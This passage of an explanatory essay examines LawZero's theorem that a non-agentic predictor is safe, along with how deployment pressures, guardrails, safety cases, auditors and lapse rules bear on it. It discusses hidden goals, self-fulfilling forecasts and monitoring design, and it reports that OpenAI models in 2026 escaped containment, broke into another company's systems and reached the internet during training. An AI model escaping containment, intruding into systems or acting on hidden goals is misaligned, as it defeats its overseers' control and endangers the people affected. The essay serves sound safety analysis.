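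In the third row, the risk with answers is the same as in the second, but the predictor now counts as safe because the company can no longer manage without it. The formula, like the guardrail, is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That is no longer true for a company that has let its chemists go. If the company kept using the formula, the predictor would look safer as the company came to depend on it more.

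Even if the predictor is perfectly honest, the argument also needs the whole course of use to stay within the budget, and that depends on the number of answers. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that adds less than 0.001 to the excess risk, and that in the worst case these additions sum. About 690 answers would then use up the budget. That takes five weeks at 20 answers a day, but only 69 minutes at 14,400 a day, the rate needed to adjust 50 plants every five minutes. To make the budget last a year at the higher rate, the guardrail would have to refuse any answer that added more than about 0.00000013, and no estimate of harm is likely to be that precise.

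Most answers about chlorine would add nothing, so this worst case is probably far too pessimistic. But somebody has to show that, and the paper leaves to future work the methods for dividing the budget between answers. A cap on total output would make this much easier.

### How many errors a disaster needs

The theorem is meant for harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. Such a harm requires many errors, or very large ones, that all advance the same plan.

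In the paper's illustration, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it has to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 replies in all. Suppose one in 100 predictors in a loss band makes any given error, and the errors are independent. The share that makes all of them is then

0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio made the same point earlier with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a game lasts about 100 moves, a player who moves at random has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning.

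Neither source applies the calculation to smaller numbers of errors, but doing so shows how quickly the protection shrinks.

| Errors needed | Share of predictors that make them all |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

The number of errors needed to cause harm depends partly on the fallback limits. While a chemist sets the doses, a predictor with the goal of poisoning the town would have to explain away the chemist's calculations, the morning's laboratory results and any complaints about the taste, probably for days. If the company connects the Predictor to the pump and replaces the chemist with an automated reviewer built on the same model, three errors could be enough: a wrong dose, a wrong harm estimate from the guardrail and a wrong verdict from the reviewer. If the company then removed the reviewer and the guardrail, the wrong dose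 alone would be enough.

More use also creates more opportunities for disaster. If the same three errors at any of 50 plants would cause one, the share of dangerous predictors could rise from one in a million to one in 20,000. If the share started at 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, multiplying it by 50 would make no practical difference.

These figures show only the direction of the effect. The one-in-100 chance is illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, whether or not those errors are correlated. The theorem excludes harms that one ordinary error could cause, so the last row of the table is outside its intended scope. A company that connects a pump therefore moves some disasters into this excluded category, but doesn't disprove the theorem.

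Correlation between errors may matter even more than their number. Neural networks learn general patterns, so one misconception can produce thousands of mistakes. If one predictor in a million had a misconception that caused all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, R_shell would be at least one in a million. Under the paper's definition, a predictor that consistently misjudged one kind of harm without having a goal would be just as dangerous as one that made the same errors in pursuit of a goal.

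Bengio and colleagues reply that such a broad misconception would clash with much else the Predictor has learned, and that training penalises contradictions. They also require training to include many questions about harm, so that errors there add to the loss. Their reply is plausible for common kinds of harm, where a lot of evidence would contradict a mistake. They accept that the rarity could disappear if the errors that matter most for harm barely affect the loss.

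### Forecasts that make themselves true

Sometimes honesty does not settle which answer the predictor should give. Suppose the water company publishes the chance of a shortage tomorrow. If it publishes a low figure, people carry on as usual and the chance is 10 per cent. If it publishes a high one, they fill their baths and the chance is 90 per cent. Both 10 and 90 per cent would be honest forecasts.

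Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of an election in which voters trust the AI so much that they elect whichever candidate it names. He said that the system then begins to have agency through its predictions, in a way that people don't control. In LawZero's design, the scaffold chooses between forecasts by a written rule, such as preferring the one less likely to lead to harm, which here would be the forecast of 10 per cent.

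In these cases, the Predictor stays disinterested only because separate code makes the choice. A company that also sold water tanks would have a reason to change the rule in that code, and nobody could show that the Predictor's forecasts were dishonest. Such cases are rare when few people follow the forecasts and become more common as more people do.

### Pressure on the training process

A customer who uses a predictor carelessly cannot change its training, but the company that trains it also wants to please customers. Some ordinary product decisions would break consequence invariance.

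Training on user ratings is a common way to improve chatbots. Bengio and colleagues count it among the sources of hidden goals because it explicitly rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them. If chemists gave higher ratings to reassuring forecasts, a predictor trained on those ratings would learn to reassure them.

The rule also forbids choosing between versions by how well they do in use. For example, a company might give two versions to different customers and keep the one whose forecasts turn out more accurate. The problem is that a forecast can make itself true. A forecast of 95 per cent that causes a panic will nearly always look right, while a forecast of 30 per cent leaves the outcome uncertain and will often look wrong. The rule allows testing both versions on old data that neither could have influenced.

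Picking the best of 20 versions once can make a dangerous one at most 20 times more likely. That hardly matters if the chance of a dangerous predictor is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but it could raise a chance of one in a million to one in 50,000. If the company then makes 20 variants of each winner and tests them again, customers' reactions start to guide the search step by step, like the clicks of the lock, and the twentyfold limit no longer applies to the whole process.

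Customers may also want a predictor with memory of earlier conversations. A company could add this without changing the network or its training, by having the scaffold paste earlier answers into each new query. Doing so would remove one of the design's barriers to coordinated errors. But banning it could weaken the guardrail, which may need the same history to detect harms that build up slowly.

The predictor also needs fresh data. The design lets a company add last year's events to its records and train a new predictor on them. Bengio said in the interview that the system would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from its own use, and that he hopes to borrow methods that companies are developing for continual learning. But the theorem covers one training run on a fixed set of data. If a company retrained every night, today's forecasts would influence tomorrow's events, which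 would become the next night's data. This may be harmless, because adding those events to the data does not in itself reward the predictor for them, but we can conclude little from the theorem about a long chain of such runs.

The earliest pressure may come from the cost of training. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee requires training a network from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars at full scale. At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. It therefore also plans to fine-tune, or continue training, a model that another developer has already built.

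Bengio acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing model loses the guarantee, but he thinks the result will probably be fine. He hopes experiments will show that models deceive people less as they get more of this training. He may be right, and an imperfect guardrail could still be better than the ones companies use now. But an existing model may already have goals, so the theorem's argument about random starting points does not apply. LawZero's planned guardrail for other companies' agents could well reach customers without the theorem's protection.

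### Harms that remain without hidden goals

Misuse and honest mistakes remain possible even if the predictor has no goals, so better evidence of non-agency is no reason to relax the limits that guard against them. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". He told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to seize power is probably now a bigger danger than losing control of AI, because he sees a way to prevent the loss of control. He also pointed out that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

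According to the paper, honest but overconfident errors should become rare as training continues, but only on average across the questions people actually ask. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be badly overconfident on some questions. If the water company moves from chlorine to a newly discovered pollutant, it could ask many more questions like these.

The theorem also excludes agents built on the Predictor, and such an agent may not have a safe equivalent of "noprediction". If it stops halfway through shutting down a treatment plant, for example, the result could be worse than if it had finished or never started. The theorem doesn't cover groups of predictors that influence each other either, so a company that uses a second copy as a reviewer cannot assume that the guarantee for one covers both.

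### What the guardrail and the scaffold can do

The best reply is that careless use does not give a trained network goals. If a developer follows the training rules and never changes the network, connecting it to a pump makes its errors more harmful but gives it no reason to make them. The claim that the Predictor has no goals therefore depends much less on the fallback limits than the claim that it will do no harm does. LawZero calls the work a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

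Bengio and colleagues also address the demand for tools. The scaffold may search the web or run programs, but only to improve the answer to the current question. Any document it finds must first go through the process that marks who said what, so that an instruction hidden in a web page is recorded as something someone wrote. Search results can inform the Predictor's answer but must not train it to influence the world. Written, audited rules must govern every choice the scaffold makes, though the paper doesn't specify who should audit them or whether the company needs a new audit each time it changes the scaffold. These restrictions would let a company offer a more useful product without breaking consequence invariance.

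The guardrail can allow for the Predictor's errors by refusing answers when the estimated risk is still well below the limit. A wide margin helps against scattered mistakes and uncertain estimates, but it helps less if the Predictor underestimates harm by a large amount. It also makes the product refuse more harmless questions, which gives the company a commercial reason to narrow the margin.

The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor's answers approach those of an ideal reasoner, and the guarded system becomes as safe as that reasoner would be behind the same guardrail. This version does not need an estimate of C_bad, but it applies only in the limit and does not establish how soon a real system gets close. It still requires the ideal reasoner's answers to stay within the risk budget over the whole period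 of use. In both versions, a company can break that requirement by multiplying the number of answers or removing the guardrail.

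## What can keep the limits in place, or show that they have gone?

If a water company multiplies its predictor's answers or switches off the guardrail, the predictor itself doesn't change, so testing it won't reveal what happened. Someone has to keep the limits in place, or at least find out when they are gone.

### Five ways to hold a limit

The times in this table are rough judgements.

| What holds the limit | Who can remove it | How quickly | Who would notice |
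|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware or network design | An engineer with access to the equipment | Hours to weeks | Anyone who inspects the wiring |
| Company policy | The company's leaders | One meeting | Staff, and outsiders only if the company publishes the change |
| A law or licence | Lawmakers or a regulator | Months to years | The public |
| Outside auditors | The company, which can also replace the auditors | Before the next audit | The auditors, if they have enough access |
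| An owner without a profit motive | The owner's directors | Weeks to months | Staff, donors and charity regulators |

If the water company's chemists want to see live pump readings beside the predictor's forecasts, an ordinary network cable could supply them, but it could also carry commands back to the pumps. A data diode has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so it can carry data in only one direction, and no software change can reverse it. Someone could still run a second cable around it. Hardware is well suited to enforcing the output limit and the no-actuator rule, but it can't make chemists think about the forecasts they read.

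Company policy governs all of these limits, and the people who lose money because of a limit can usually change it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for updates among the features that AI companies' safety policies share. Companies need to update their policies as evidence comes in, but the same process makes it easy to drop a limit for other reasons.

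Laws change more slowly and in public, as with the EU's postponement of its rules on human oversight. A law can also make it harder for a company to weaken its own policy quietly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, and to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days of making it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company plans to comply with this act and the EU's AI Act. The Californian rule doesn't stop a developer from loosening a limit, and it wouldn't apply to a water company. A licence gives more protection because a regulator can withdraw it, as the FAA can withdraw its approval for long flights by twin-engine aircraft.

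A non-profit owner has no shareholders to please, but it still needs money. OpenAI began as a non-profit and in 2019 set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. It replaced this cap with ordinary shares in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were watching the non-profit's control of the company, and after talks with them it kept the power to appoint the company's directors. LawZero has no investors, but it will need funding for a full-scale Scientist AI, and its funders may want a say in the AI's limits.

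### What OpenAI tightened in autumn 2026

During a test in July 2026, some of OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. Because OpenAI's models are agents, its experience shows how a company treats containment, not how a predictor behaves.

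On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and then added blocks in two independent layers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the broader rule, which cuts off internet access when frontier models are trained.

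OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the new arrangement. 日本時事新聞 explains that sandboxes restrict what a model can touch, virtual machines separate its work from the computers it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job.

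OpenAI also built a central halt system, described in its *Control Room*. The system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops output if Control Room itself fails. The halt takes effect in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgets to write a stop function into a program.

In September, the decision to stop the job was the slow part. Monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top priority, they took about five times that long. The automatic stop would have prevented nearly all of the delay, while a 35-second halt would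 have made little difference.

Eight days after the incident, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines require another employee to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report. The senior research, safety and science leaders who review the case can each veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, but that rule would not have helped on 20 September, because somebody was looking at the alert within minutes.

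Giving each reviewer a veto is better than a majority vote, but all the reviewers work for the company and may face the same pressure. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of blocking an unjustified run, one in eight such runs would get through. Half would get through if the reviewers always agreed with each other.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models, and it reported delays to its research. It accepted these burdens soon after two visible failures, but the extra computing will still be needed long after people have stopped talking about those failures. It is too early to tell whether the rules will last.

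The strictest containment also applies only during research, before a model has any customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI isolates and monitors models at this stage because it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI requires a safety review before this step and another before public release, and at each step it relies more on the model's good behaviour.

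### Auditors by the end of December

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that set no dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they have since met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that came out of the meeting. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review compliance.

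Little is known about what the auditors will do. As Stan lists it, the commitment is only to hire an auditor, and no date is set for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The list also doesn't specify whether auditors will see internal records, whether they can publish their findings, or whether a bad finding would stop anything.

OpenAI has gone further on access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI writes the protocols and can end the arrangement, so the assessments protect better against unnoticed erosion than against a deliberate decision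 to loosen a limit.

How often auditors check matters as much as what they have access to. If an auditor visits once a year, a limit will have been gone for six months on average before the auditor finds out. The water company could run automatic dosing all summer before anyone outside the company noticed.

### A safety case that can expire

A safety case covers a system only "in a given context", as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* puts it. When the context changes, the argument may no longer apply, but the document doesn't show this. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed connecting the argument to data from the running system, so that engineers learn when an assumption has stopped being true. Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024).

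The main tool is the safety performance indicator, which comes from UL 4600, a US safety standard for self-driving vehicles. It links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case, and the claim fails if the measurement crosses the threshold. Suppose a carmaker claims that its cars hardly ever pass within a metre of a cyclist. If they do so more often than the threshold allows, the claim fails, even if nobody has been hurt.

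This suits predictors well because a company can count answers, missed errors and cables, though not the near misses of a hidden goal. Suppose the water company uses its predictor at one plant, asks it about 20 questions a day and accepts only probabilities rounded to two decimal places.

| Limit | Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Permission lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | The predictor releases at most 200 bits a day | Bits in all its answers, counted where they leave its computer | Any day's total exceeds 200 |
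| Human review | Chemists catch at least 90% of bad answers | How many of 100 planted errors they catch each quarter | They miss more than four |
| No-actuator rule | No answer changes anything before a person decides | Number of connected tools | The number is above zero |

The cap of 200 bits allows for 30 answers a day. The company counts bits because a count of answers would not reflect a change in their length. One 500-word explanation carries up to about 25,000 bits, so the indicator would cross its threshold on the first day someone switched explanations on.

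For the review indicator, software mixes wrong answers in with the real ones and withdraws each one after the chemist has judged it, so a planted error that the chemist misses never reaches the valve. Airports similarly add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The threshold of four misses comes from the binomial distribution. Chemists who catch 90 per cent of errors have about a 2 per cent chance of missing four or fewer out of 100, while those who catch 98 per cent have about a 95 per cent chance. At six minutes each, the 100 checks take ten hours a quarter. They may also improve the review, since people look harder when they expect to find something.

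To count tools, the company could scan its network every week for any route from the predictor to something that acts. It could also test for actuators directly by sending a false answer to the screen, under supervision, and watching whether it changes a pump or triggers a payment or email before anyone acts. This test wouldn't detect a chemist who copies every answer to the valve without thinking, but the planted errors would.

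These indicators can show that a limit has gone, but not that a remaining limit would work against a predictor with hidden goals, because the predictor's misleading answers might look nothing like the errors the company thought to plant.

The company then needs a rule about what happens at the threshold. An alarm requires somebody to stop a profitable system. With a lapsing permission, the system stops by default and somebody has to justify starting it again. The rule can be written as

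permission to operate = every indicator is within its threshold, and every reading is recent

The second condition matters because a busy company is more likely to skip a measurement than to falsify one. A missing measurement should count as a failing result, just as OpenAI's halt system stops models when the system itself breaks down.

Frequent checks help a lot. With yearly checks, the highest acceptable chance of hidden goals in the earlier calculation was about 5.5 in 100,000. Quarterly checks would raise that to about 34 in 100,000, and weekly checks to about 90 in 100,000, close to the 100 in 100,000 that is acceptable when nothing is ever lost.

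Some existing rules partly address this problem. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to describe foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold, and to update their reports when that justification has been materially undermined. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* mentions a similar duty to revise reports when new integrations raise the risk. But a company can revise a report and keep operating. OpenAI's September guidelines are stricter. 卜 reports that they require a plan to pause all affected training runs immediately when a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

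### What to do when a limit has gone

Suppose the chemists miss 40 of the 100 planted errors, and the company cautiously assumes that review would no longer stop a predictor with hidden goals. As before, each working limit fails one time in ten, and the company tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

| What the company does | Chance that all limits fail | Highest acceptable chance of hidden goals |
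|---|---|---|
| Restores proper review | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Adds an independent check that is as good | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Adds a check that shares the predictor's fault half the time | 0.0055 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Carries on with the two remaining limits | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Argues from non-agency alone | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Restoring the limit is the simplest choice because the original safety case applies again. It may mean hiring another chemist or running fewer queries on the predictor. It is practical only while the organization still employs people who know how to do the review.

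A replacement has to be independent of the predictor, so a second copy of the same model won't do. A dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine would qualify, but it wouldn't prevent a dose that was too low, so the company would also need a separate check, such as a sensor that raises an alarm when chlorine falls below a safe level.

The company could also restrict what the predictor is used for, for example by letting it forecast next month's demand for water but not set doses. If this made a disaster ten times less likely even after every limit had failed, the two remaining limits would be enough for a 1-in-1,000 chance of hidden goals. But customers would lose something they were paying for, so the company would be tempted to lift the restriction before it had fixed the review.

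Or the company can argue the case again on non-agency alone. This is legitimate if it says openly that it no longer counts on any limits and shows that its evidence for non-agency meets the much stricter figure. It also has to check whether that evidence depends on the old way of working, as parts of LawZero's theorem would. Under the lapse rule, the company must make this argument before it restarts the system. Without the rule, it might gradually come to rely on non-agency without anyone having defended the change.

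### Indicators can erode too

The same pressures may also wear down the indicators. Chemists may learn to recognise planted errors, or managers may plant easier ones. The company may decide that an automatic email doesn't count as a tool. Someone can raise a threshold just before a reading crosses it, or waive a limit repeatedly, as one NASA manager did for flight after flight with a launch constraint on the shuttle's seals.

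Indicators can help show that limits have eroded, because a weakened indicator leaves better evidence than a lapsed habit. Nobody records it when a busy chemist stops recalculating doses, but a manager who changes "more than four" to "more than ten" leaves an old number, a new number and a date. If the company has published its thresholds in advance, outsiders can ask what evidence justified the change.

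An auditor can also test the indicator. Suppose the company reports that its chemists caught 98 of 100 planted errors, but when an auditor plants 50 of her own without warning, they catch only 30. Then the company's planted errors have become too easy, or the chemists have learned to recognize them. The test takes a few days, and the auditor doesn't need to understand the predictor. Auditors need checking too, but those who work for a regulator, or whom the company can't dismiss, at least don't answer to the managers who want the limit loosened.

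The reply is weaker when permission lapses. If stopping the predictor would leave a city without safe water, the company will ask for a waiver and will probably get one, regardless of the rule. So a lapse rule is credible only if the company can manage without the predictor. The company could show this by having its chemists set the doses unaided one day a month, and a missed practice day could be another reason for permission to lapse.
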